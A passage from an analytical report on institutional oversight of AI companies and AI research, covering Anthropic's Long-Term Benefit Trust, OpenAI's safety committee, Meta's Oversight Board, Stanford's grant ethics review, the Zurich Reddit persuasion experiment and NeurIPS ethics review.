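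The founders therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees own no shares in the company. In 2023 Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to the Trust. The shares carry no right to profits, but they let the trustees elect and remove some of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then a second and a third as time passed or the company raised more money. The three helped draft the design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know it well but are not neutral judges of whether it works.

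Anthropic had promised the Trust a majority of the board within four years, and the Trust got it in about three. Its early choices included two technology executives, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. On 14 April 2026, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, which gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control*). The Trust now has the right to fill four of the seven seats.

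The trustees have changed quickly. They serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company. The company's board picked the first five, who included Christiano, now on OpenAI's committee. In January 2026 two of the remaining founding trustees left, and Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), by late October Bernanke and Stubbs were serving with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank, and the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity. Cuéllar was no longer listed, one seat was empty, and Shah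 was the only one of the original five still serving.

Nobody on that list is mainly known for research on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, read the company's stock-market filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. The lack of safety researchers may not be a defect in a group whose job is to choose directors, but it would be a serious one if the members had to decide for themselves whether a model was dangerous.

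The company must notify the trustees before it takes certain major actions. The trustees can also request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential data, or when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. This is a stronger right than most advisory boards have, but to use it the trustees have to know what to ask for.

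From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could override the Trust by changing its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust's power grew. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. The argument is reasonable, since five unelected people with permanent control of a powerful company could also do harm. But Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement when it announced the Trust, and neither the company's description nor the lawyers' gives the size of the majority. The size matters because large investors could easily arrange an override that needs 67 percent of the votes, but one that needs 95 percent would hardly ever happen.

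Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who holds the other votes. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single Class F share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Other employees get Class E shares, which carry a vote on only a few subjects. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

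If he is right, Anthropic's rules give formal power to the kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their way, while Anthropic's founders and enough of its employees could do so lawfully and keep their jobs. This arrangement has some merit, because it moves the override away from outside investors, and Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than its shareholders do. However, a check on management is weaker if management and the people who work for it can remove it.

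### From choosing directors to stopping a model

The Trust itself cannot stop a model's release. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make the most important decisions and did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day ones. In 2026, it described the trustees as advising the board and company leaders on critical decisions. Their role in any particular release is therefore advisory, though they have unusual leverage over the people they advise.

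Suppose the trustees learn in early March that managers will release a model on the 20th, and they think it is too dangerous. They can tell the directors. The four directors elected by the Trust can outvote the other three if they all agree, but if one sides with management, they lose 4 to 3. The trustees could then replace that director, but they would have to find a candidate, consult colleagues and explain the matter to someone new to the evidence. The new board could order a delay. If the chief executive refused, the board could dismiss him, but it would then face its staff as OpenAI's directors did. Each step is lawful, but it is hard to imagine all of them happening before the 20th.

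It is unclear whether a release has to come before the board. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 left the decision to the chief executive and an internal safety officer, who had to inform the board and the Trust before proceeding. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker in November 2026 that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a decision. A board can give itself the decision by passing a resolution, but until it does, a director who wants to stop a model has to raise the matter rather than wait for it to appear on the agenda.

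Anthropic defends the indirect method on the grounds that extreme events are rare, while incentives are always present. A majority of directors who answer to the Trust can choose a careful chief executive, pay for security and reward managers for testing models properly. These choices affect every model, not just the one a veto would stop. Narasimhan has spent years getting medicines through regulators, and may ask better questions about a launch than a trustee whose only power is a veto. All this could make Anthropic safer, but it would be difficult to credit the Trust, because an ordinary board with the same founders might have made similar choices.

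OpenAI's committee has more direct power over releases, while Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the company. A developer could combine these strengths by giving outsiders such as Anthropic's trustees a technical staff and requiring their consent before each major release, but neither company has done so. This arrangement would give five people a great deal of commercial power, and they would probably block some safe releases and approve some unsafe ones.

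### Vetoes that nobody has seen

In November 2025 O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. His refusal doesn't show whether it had. A chair who wants to keep vetoes confidential must also refuse to say when there have been none, because otherwise declining to answer would reveal that there had been one.

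At least three explanations could account for why the committee is not publicly known to have vetoed a release. The prospect of a veto may lead staff to fix a model's faults before the committee sees them. The committee may be weak and approve whatever managers bring. Or it may have delayed several releases in private, while OpenAI told customers that the models needed more work.

If most delays stay secret, a record with no known delays is only weak evidence that a review committee is powerless. Suppose, hypothetically, that an effective committee would delay one major release in ten, a powerless one would delay none, and an observer initially thinks the two equally likely. If every delay became public, the chance of seeing none in twenty releases under an effective committee would be 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. After twenty releases with no known delay, the observer should therefore put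 the chance that the committee is effective at about 11 percent. If only one delay in ten became public, the chance of seeing none would rise to about 82 percent, and the observer should still put the chance that the committee is effective at about 45 percent.

Deterrence changes the calculation in the same way. If fear of the committee leads engineers to fix nine out of ten of the faults that would have caused a delay, only one release in a hundred needs a delay, and the chance of a record with no vetoes is again 82 percent. People who say that a board with no vetoes works by deterrence may therefore be right, but the lack of vetoes is not evidence for their view.

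Even a public halt may not show whether a company's reviewers caused it. OpenAI delayed a model in September 2026 over concerns its researchers had voiced, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), and in November Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay in training. OpenAI's researchers may have acted alone, expected the committee to object, or written down what the committee had already demanded.

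The Trust's record is even harder to interpret, because the Trust would probably use its power by not reappointing a director, and directors leave boards for many ordinary reasons. The one public act resembling a veto, Altman's dismissal, probably weakened deterrence at OpenAI for a time, because managers learned that they could survive the board's strongest measure. The committee's narrower power may have restored some deterrence, but only if managers believe that its members would use that power.

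### Records that would tell the explanations apart

The easiest useful disclosure would be for OpenAI to publish each year how many releases the committee considered, allowed unchanged, allowed with conditions and delayed. Three delays in a year would show that the committee uses its power. A count of zero delays would rule out secret vetoes, but it wouldn't show whether the committee's power deterred OpenAI from proposing risky releases or the committee was too weak to stop them.

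Outsiders would need dated documents from before the committee's involvement to tell whether it deters developers or is weak. If a model's launch plan changed in the two weeks before a briefing, and the engineers' messages mention what the committee would accept, the committee deters them. If its members objected in writing and the model still came out on the planned day with the planned safeguards, the committee is weak. One such case would be more informative than years of quiet approvals. The documents should also show when members received the test results, because a committee that gets them the evening before a launch does not deter anyone.

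The most useful disclosures about the Trust concern its rules more than events. Anthropic could state who must consent to a major release and exactly which votes can override the trustees. An outsider who knew these rules could at least work out whether the trustees would have time to act. Anthropic could also report how often the trustees asked for information, how often the company refused, and whether the trustees have ever removed a director over safety.

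Companies have fair reasons to keep some of this private. A detailed account of why a model failed could help someone attack it, and people suing the company would certainly quote it. Publicity might also make the committee more reluctant to use its veto if each veto moved the share price. But a yearly total reveals no technical secrets, and companies could withhold the documents for a few years or show them only to an outsider bound by confidentiality. California's attorney general already has a signed agreement about the committee's powers and would be a natural person to ask how often the committee has used them. Companies do not currently have to publish this information, which is why, as Aprill told Stokel-Walker, "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed".

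## Keeping reviewers independent of the company they judge

A company can influence a review board without telling it what to decide, by choosing sympathetic members, giving them short contracts, or keeping the most important questions from the board. Over time this can lead to capture, in which reviewers come to serve the interests of those they review. Reviewers can be captured without being corrupt if they come to see problems as the company does, or if they avoid disagreements for fear of losing their funding.

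Schuett and colleagues distinguish internal ethics boards, made up of employees, from external ones, which are separate legal entities with a contract with the company. Members of an internal board can more easily find out what the company is doing, but managers can disband the board whenever they like, and members who oppose a product may suffer for it at work. An external board is safer from such pressure but knows less about the company. The largest experiment with an external board so far is at Meta, whose board rules on social media posts rather than AI models.

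### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Facebook, now called Meta, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, after scandals over its users' personal data and hate speech in Myanmar. The Board has about 20 part-time members from around the world and took its first cases in October 2020. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up under Meta's own rules and international human rights law.

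Meta pays the Oversight Board's members through a trust, which it funds and whose trustees it appoints. The trust funds a company that the trustees manage, and the company has contracts with the members. The trustees also approve the Board's yearly budget, according to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019). Meta therefore chose the people who control the money, but it does not approve the members' pay or expenses itself.

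### Choosing and removing members

A company's directors can appoint a review board's first members themselves, as Axon's did, or leave the choice to a special committee, as Meta did. Schuett and colleagues lean towards a committee, because choosing members takes time and expertise, and a bad choice can destroy the board, as happened at Google. They also prefer that the board choose its own later members, since a company that fills every vacancy can gradually change the board's direction. Meta's Oversight Board has a committee for this, and anyone may suggest candidates. But members may choose people who think as they do.

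Meta's employees, their spouses and its former employees cannot join the Oversight Board, and Meta cannot fire members, according to Meta's *oversight board facts*. These rules exclude people with obvious conflicts of interest, but would not necessarily exclude a professor who hopes Meta will fund her laboratory. A new board should therefore also ask candidates about money they expect to receive.

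Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three years and can be reappointed twice. Schuett and colleagues argue that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and that nobody should lose a seat over a decision. But refusing to reappoint someone has the same effect as removing them and requires no reason. At the Oversight Board, a committee of members recommends who stays, which makes it hard for Meta to punish a critic this way. Where the company controls reappointment, one long term that cannot be renewed would be safer.

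Secure terms of office do not protect reviewers if the company can end the whole panel. In 2016 DeepMind, an AI company in London owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, appointed independent reviewers for its health business, DeepMind Health, which was building an app for hospital staff. The reviewers published reports in 2017 and 2018, and in the second they asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet later told it to break its promises. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google, and the panel came to an end without DeepMind having to dismiss a reviewer or dispute a finding. To survive a reorganisation like this one, a panel needs a contract that also binds whoever takes over the product.

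### Who pays

In 2019, Meta promised the Oversight Board's trust $130 million, which it expected to last about six years. In 2022, it promised another $150 million over three years. In 2024, it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. The trust can spend the money only on the Board, and Meta cannot take back what it has already paid, even if it dislikes a ruling.

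Meta can, however, reduce the Oversight Board's funding in the next round. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly, had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. The Board's staff were expecting layoffs. In May, Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough money to keep the Board running through 2028.

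Platformer linked the cuts to the cost of AI infrastructure and a shift from human to automated moderation, and there is no sign that Meta made them to punish the Board. Even so, the members now know roughly when the money may run out and who will decide whether there is more. A company could reduce this leverage by paying several years ahead on a rolling basis. If it paid each January for the year five years away, reviewers who lost its support could still work for almost five years.

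Another solution is to have several companies pay. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer who sits on the Board, said on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that if the Board were starting today, Meta should not be its only funder. The Board had approached other companies, but they refused. Yoshino thought they did so because they saw the Board as belonging to Meta, worried about confidentiality, and could read its published rulings for free. People at other platforms had told Kate Klonick, a law professor who studied the Board's creation, that their reputations were not bad enough to need such a board. As of April 2026, Meta had also declined to go ahead with the Board's plan to work for other companies, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

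### Binding rulings and optional recommendations

Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on whether a post must stay up or come down. In 2023 the Board ordered it to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence. Yoshino recalled that the Board's members feared Hun Sen would ban Facebook from the country or shut down the internet. Meta took the video down, and Yoshino says it has obeyed every such ruling.

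The promise has little legal force. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law-review article, describes the Board as existing at its creator's whim and notes that its rulings technically bind no one. A contract with penalties would be stronger, but Schuett and colleagues note that a company that broke it would, at worst, be liable for the breach.

The Board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. Meta must reply publicly within 60 days but can reject them. Yoshino believes these recommendations have had more effect than the rulings, because many of the disputed decisions were plain mistakes that Meta would have corrected if anyone there had looked properly.

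Yoshino and Lemos (2026) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations by July 2026. By the Board's own count, Meta had adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

The Board's figure of 75 percent is hard to reconcile with an earlier count. By May 2024 the Board had made 266 recommendations. Meta had carried out 75 of them at least partly and reported progress on 81, according to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board made just 53 decisions in 2023*, while five awaited a reply. Meta had declined, omitted or reframed the other 105, or had claimed some progress without giving the Board proof. Even if Meta has since carried out all those in progress or awaiting a reply, and every new recommendation up to a total of 300, that would make only 195, or 65 percent. The Board's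 75 percent must therefore include some of the 105. Meta may have changed its mind about them or supplied the proof later, or the Board may now be using a looser definition.

These figures depend heavily on what is counted. Meta's *Key Highlights* (2022) also gave a figure of 75 percent, but it included recommendations whose feasibility Meta was still exploring. Only Meta and the Board seem to have published counts. The Board's public tracker sorts Meta's progress into seven categories (Oversight Board, *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations*). One of them combines changes that Meta reports without published proof and work that Meta says it already does. An outsider who wants to know whether the Board constrains Meta should leave that category out, because the unproved changes may not have happened and work Meta was already doing is not a change.

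Some of the Board's recommendations clearly had an effect. Meta used to remove posts with the Persian slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to" or "down with" Iran's supreme leader. The Board recommended allowing it in the context of protests, and Meta said it had complied but offered no evidence. The Board's staff checked with CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Meta owned, and found about 30 percent more posts with the slogan on Instagram but no significant change on Facebook (Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board*). The Instagram result is better evidence that the Board constrained Meta than any overall percentage, because Meta had been removing the slogan before the Board objected.

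Other successes are less certain. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta for a way to measure its efforts to protect elections, including public metrics. The Board wrote in its five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, that Meta had confirmed carrying this out in June 2025, but that the Board had not yet seen the new framework in use. The Oversight Board (2026) complained in October that Meta still had no public metrics showing whether its enforcement worked.

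### What reviewers get to see

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, loosen its hate-speech rules and rely on user reports to find many kinds of violation. The Board could not block the changes, because its binding power covers only individual posts. It objected that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree*. It later recommended that Meta study how the new hate-speech rules might harm gay and transgender people, and that it reduce those risks. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table updated in June 2026, lists the company as still "assessing feasibility" almost a year after its first reply.

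The change also affected the rulings that do bind Meta. The Board judges posts partly by Meta's rules, so when Meta loosens a rule, it changes one of the standards the Board applies. The Board also applies human rights law, which Meta cannot rewrite. If an AI company's managers could rewrite its safety framework without its reviewers' consent, the reviewers would need an outside standard too.

Meta can also choose not to seek the Oversight Board's guidance. In May 2022 it withdrew a request for guidance on posts about the war in Ukraine, a decision the Board called "disappointing" (Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022)). In 2026 Platformer's sources said that Meta was sending the Board fewer cases and policy questions. The Board can still choose cases from users' appeals, but an AI company's reviewers may have no similar source. Their contract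 should therefore list what the company must bring them, such as every major release and every change to the safety rules.

Reviewers also need information that the company has not selected. Under a legal settlement, Meta proposes and pays an outside reviewer to check its delivery of housing ads, and the Justice Department must consent to the choice. But according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the reviewer works from data that Meta supplies, has no privileged access to internal data and runs no test ads. The reviewer can therefore find errors in Meta's calculations but would have trouble detecting false data.

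### Captured or merely sidelined

Some evidence suggests that the Oversight Board has become too comfortable with Meta. Engadget noticed that the Board's report on 2023 contained no criticism of the company. Klonick said that senior people at Meta who had once opposed the Board had come to like it, partly because it does difficult thinking for the policy staff. That may only mean the Board gives good advice, but if managers find it so helpful, it probably hasn't constrained them much.

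The Board's public statements since then suggest that its members are still independent of Meta. In October 2026, five months after new funding was announced, its co-chairs criticised Meta for removing an American protest group's account before the midterm elections and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, who was running for re-election. Captured reviewers would probably have kept quiet. Meta seems instead to have sidelined the Board by letting its members say what they like while making the biggest decisions without them.

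Publication helps outsiders judge whether reviewers are independent. The Board publishes its rulings with reasons, so a critic can check whether it has become more lenient over the years. Its list of cases also shows which subjects it never gets to rule on.

### A similar board for AI companies

Yoshino and Lemos propose that AI companies set up independent bodies to rule on specific decisions. They want these bodies to have irrevocable funding, draw members from around the world, and publish their decisions with reasons. Members would serve staggered fixed terms, so that nobody could replace most of them at once. They could lose their seats only for cause. The company would have to reply publicly to both binding decisions and advice. Yoshino and Lemos find Anthropic's trust too secretive by these standards, and its trustees' one-year terms too short.

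Both are members of the Oversight Board, and they made the proposal three months after the news that Meta might stop funding the Board. One option under discussion was a new entity that would do similar work for other platforms. They therefore had some interest in convincing other companies of the need for such a body, although Yoshino has also been frank about the Board's faults.

Kevin Frazier objected in the podcast that ruling on a hateful post is fairly easy, but deciding whether a company should release an AI agent that might replace thousands of workers takes expertise, time and resources that few reviewers have. Yoshino replied that the structure carries over: independent overseers, standards the company cannot change alone, and transparency. He and Lemos had argued in their article that the technical questions differ but the problem of constraining powerful private companies is fundamentally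 the same.

The reply is convincing about how to choose and protect reviewers, but it does not show that they could judge a model. Board members can read a disputed post themselves, and Meta can restore it if they were wrong to remove it. To judge a model, they would need test results that only specialists can produce. A company also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Board is slow, allowing itself 30 days even for urgent cases. It has never had the power to stop one of Meta's products, so Meta's good record of compliance comes from decisions that hurt the company much less than cancelling a release would.

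The Board's experience better supports a more modest proposal by another member, Suzanne Nossel. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, she argues that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, should be able to contest harmful answers and unexplained refusals, and that independent experts should review them. Reviewers could handle these complaints one at a time and after the event, much as the Board handles posts. They would still need another power to stop a dangerous model before its release.

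## Reviewing AI research before it starts or is published

Most AI products begin as research, and reviewers who see a project at that stage can still change what it becomes. They can step in when researchers apply for money, just before an experiment starts, or when researchers submit a paper. Grant applicants can change the research question, the data and the team. Those choices are mostly settled once an experiment is ready to start, but reviewers can still protect the people it would involve. At publication, researchers can usually change only the paper and the terms on which they release their code and data.

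### Before the money arrives

In 2020, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began requiring applicants for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence to complete an ethics review before they received the money. Applicants attach a statement that describes their project's main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The ESR added this second part because some early applicants had named a risk and then only argued that it was unlikely.

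The wording of the question matters, because researchers asked about risks tend to write about familiar ones. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* describes a funding round in which applicants had to assess the risks of their work. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. At Stanford, 14 of 35 statements in the first year raised problems that an IRB should handle, such as participants' consent.

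The institute first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and passes on only those it wants to fund. At least two professors, usually from different disciplines, read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that raised the most concern. It recommends some proposals for funding immediately and sends others back with questions. The ESR's chairs then negotiate with the researchers. The panel can recommend against a grant, but only as a last resort.

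In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, according to Bernstein and colleagues. Six were for large grants and 35 for seed grants, which are small sums for early work. The panel sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, which together made up 39 percent of the total. It eventually supported all 41.

One of the large projects was to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also worried that software rewarded for keeping pupils engaged would concentrate on those who were easiest to engage. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity. A smaller project was to develop sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. Its researchers promised to explain the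 privacy protections in every paper they published. The tutor team's promises would affect the product itself, but a manufacturer could ignore what the sensor team wrote about privacy.

In a survey of the researchers with seed grants, 58 percent said the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Among those whose proposals the panel had sent back, the figure was 67 percent. But only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change, although one of them had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Another six had barely started and only expected the review to affect their work. One said the panel's advice might have changed the project if the team had not already collected its data.

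These answers are weak evidence that the review constrained researchers. Researchers may credit the panel with an idea they would have had anyway, or call a new paragraph in the proposal a change of design. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that some had applied because they liked the idea of the review. Researchers from 12 of the 35 projects did not answer the survey. If the ESR had influenced none of those projects, the share influenced would fall from 58 to about 38 percent. The panel did identify risks that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 small proposals. That result is firmer because it comes from documents, but it shows only that the panel had something to add.

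By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals for over $67 million of research, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. The letter describes a project to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, work that someone could misuse to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger precautions than the researchers had offered. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for help. The ESR then began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The most common risks listed in the letter were bias, in 80 percent of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61 percent. The letter gives no figures on how many projects changed or whether researchers kept their promises.

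The institute still required the review for its 2025 seed grants of up to $75,000 each. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) lists the ESR's recommendation among the criteria for choosing projects, so the panel's opinion can affect who gets the money. The Stanford Daily had earlier described the ESR as an advisory panel that was not meant to decide who gets funded. Grant recipients must report on their findings and impact after a year, but the call does not require them to say whether they kept their promises to the panel. Adding that requirement would take little effort and provide much better evidence than another survey.

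Eleven of the 16 researchers interviewed in the first year agreed to some extent that the ESR should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. Some engineers feared that a panel with this power would block research into dangerous questions that somebody ought to study. A medical researcher doubted that the panel deserved much authority, since it would suffer no consequences if a project it had approved did harm. In response to worries about academic freedom, Bernstein and colleagues say that researchers can look for money elsewhere. This is a fair answer, but it means that a refusal may only delay a professor with other funding.

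### Before the experiment starts

In April 2024 a researcher at the University of Zurich presented four planned studies to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. One would test how well AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The committee called this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

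The researchers went ahead without telling the forum's members. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 (Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025)), and AI accounts posted 1,783 comments (The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*). Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum banned AI-generated comments. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it and could not have done the study if they had disclosed the use of AI.

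That explanation shows that if the researchers had fully obeyed the forum's rules, as the committee had asked, they could not have run this experiment there without an exception from the moderators. The committee's advice therefore came close to a refusal, but the university said that the committee's opinions were not legally binding and that researchers were responsible for their own work.

Even a binding refusal might not have stopped the study. The lead researcher left the university in September 2024 and started the study afterwards, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university said that none of its researchers or students were working on the project when it took place. A university ethics committee's power normally comes from the university's control over its staff, so the committee may be unable to stop a researcher who has left.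 A platform could close this gap by requiring proof of current approval before it lets anyone experiment on its users, although this would not stop people who never ask for permission.

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in late April 2025. They had already complained to the university, which replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It is unclear how the warning fits with the university's statement that nobody from Zurich was involved at the time. The university also said that it could not block publication, and that blocking it would be disproportionate because the study had produced important insights at minimal risk. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics" she had ever seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated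 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

Reddit made formal legal demands, and the researchers apologised. The university told Research Live that they then decided "of their own accord" not to publish the results (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Public anger and the threat of legal action probably influenced them more than the committee had a year earlier. By then the comments had been online for months, and the forum's members could no longer refuse to take part. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments begin.

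The researchers could have run a less intrusive study. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. They also said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. A test on old discussions would have been less realistic, because it cannot show whether a live argument changes the mind of the person who started the discussion. An ethics committee has to judge whether that loss of realism is acceptable, but in Zurich the researchers made the judgment themselves.

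Facebook had faced fewer obstacles when it ran a similar experiment in January 2012. For a week it altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to test whether emotions spread through the site, hiding some of their friends' cheerful posts from one group and some of the gloomy ones from another. Users' own posts shifted very slightly in the same direction as the posts they saw. Nobody had told the users about the experiment. When Facebook published the study in 2014 with researchers from Cornell University, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised it. Facebook defended the purpose of the research but later admitted that it had gone about it the wrong way, according to Swissinfo.

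Cornell's IRB had decided that it did not need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the Cornell researchers had access only to the results. Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, because it was a private company using its own money. The Zurich researchers at least had to show their plan to a committee, and the owner of the platform they used could suspend their accounts and threaten to sue. Facebook ran its experiment on its own platform without needing outside approval, and no outsider could have stopped it because nobody outside the project knew about it.

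### When the results are ready

Conferences have some power over AI researchers, because researchers publish much of their best work there and an acceptance can help them get a job or a promotion. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require a statement of each paper's possible effects on society, good and bad. It also introduced an ethics review, in which ethics specialists examine papers that technical reviewers have flagged as worrying.

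The organisers have published these figures:

| Year | Papers flagged or reviewed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 reviewed | Four rejected on ethical grounds, seven accepted conditionally |
| 2021 | 265 flagged out of 9,122 | One rejected on ethical grounds, eight accepted conditionally |
| 2022 | 474 or 500 flagged out of 10,858 | Ethics chairs recommended rejecting or conditionally accepting four dataset papers |
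| 2023 | 502 flagged out of 13,321 | No number of rejections given |

The 2020 figures come from the conference's program chairs, as quoted in the blog Computational Complexity (2021). For 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives the higher count, and the next year's retrospective by NeurIPS (2023) gives the lower one.

The drop from four rejections to one does not show that research had become more ethical. In 2020 the specialists looked only at papers that had a good chance of acceptance on technical grounds, while in 2021 they looked at every flagged paper. The organisers also said in 2021 that they wanted to educate authors rather than police them, and in most cases the specialists only advised authors to discuss a problem in the paper. The eight papers accepted conditionally are better evidence of constraint, because their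 authors had to make changes before the conference would publish them, and all of them did.

The NeurIPS 2021 organisers rejected only one paper through ethics review, because its authors could not realistically have made the required changes before the final version was due (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021, *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*). If reviewers had seen the project a year earlier, they might have had time to get it changed.

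Chance also played a large part in which papers the specialists saw. That year, as an experiment, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Late in the process, the organisers searched all submissions for certain keywords and found papers on surveillance and face generation that nobody had flagged, as well as papers using datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. When two specialists reviewed a paper, they disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it had an ethical problem. In about a third of cases both found no problem, often because a technical reviewer had flagged the paper for poor presentation or plagiarism.

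NeurIPS replaced its compulsory impact statement with a checklist in 2021 and adopted a code of ethics in 2023. Authors now state whether their research conforms to the code and whether their paper discusses possible harms. A short answer can be enough. *ARA* (2026), a paper on using AI to assess whether research can be reproduced, answers the question about the code with "Yes" and a sentence saying that its authors reviewed and followed it. They may well have done so, but a reviewer cannot tell from that sentence. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) reports that authors tend to avoid critical discussion of risks in impact statements, perhaps because they expect reviewers to hold it against them.

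The ethics specialists still have no vote. NeurIPS (2026) said in its call for volunteers that the program committee alone accepts or rejects papers, and that it rejects a paper for a gross violation of the code only in rare cases. In past cases, the organisers gave authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. For 2026, each specialist reviewed up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July. The conference does not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish its ethics review. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the committee followed the specialists' advice.

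Other conferences have similarly tight schedules. At the 2025 meeting of ACL, the main association for research on computational language processing, the ethics chairs had to send their recommendations to the program chairs at least 48 hours before authors learned the decisions, according to ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook*. Two days is enough time to reject a paper or attach a condition, but hardly enough to investigate how a company collected its data.

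A conference's program committee is more independent of AI companies than most of the boards those companies have set up, because OpenAI or Google cannot dismiss it, cut its budget or overrule its refusal of a paper. The field is not fully separate from industry, since the two chairs of ethics review at NeurIPS in 2026 worked for Microsoft and Intel, but neither company could make the conference accept a paper.

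### What a refusal leaves untouched

A conference can reject a paper, but the authors still have the model and the data, and they can post the paper online or submit it to another conference. Rejection also comes too late to prevent any harm the research caused to people. The Zurich researchers took their preliminary results offline after the scandal, but Retraction Watch had already downloaded a copy and linked to it.

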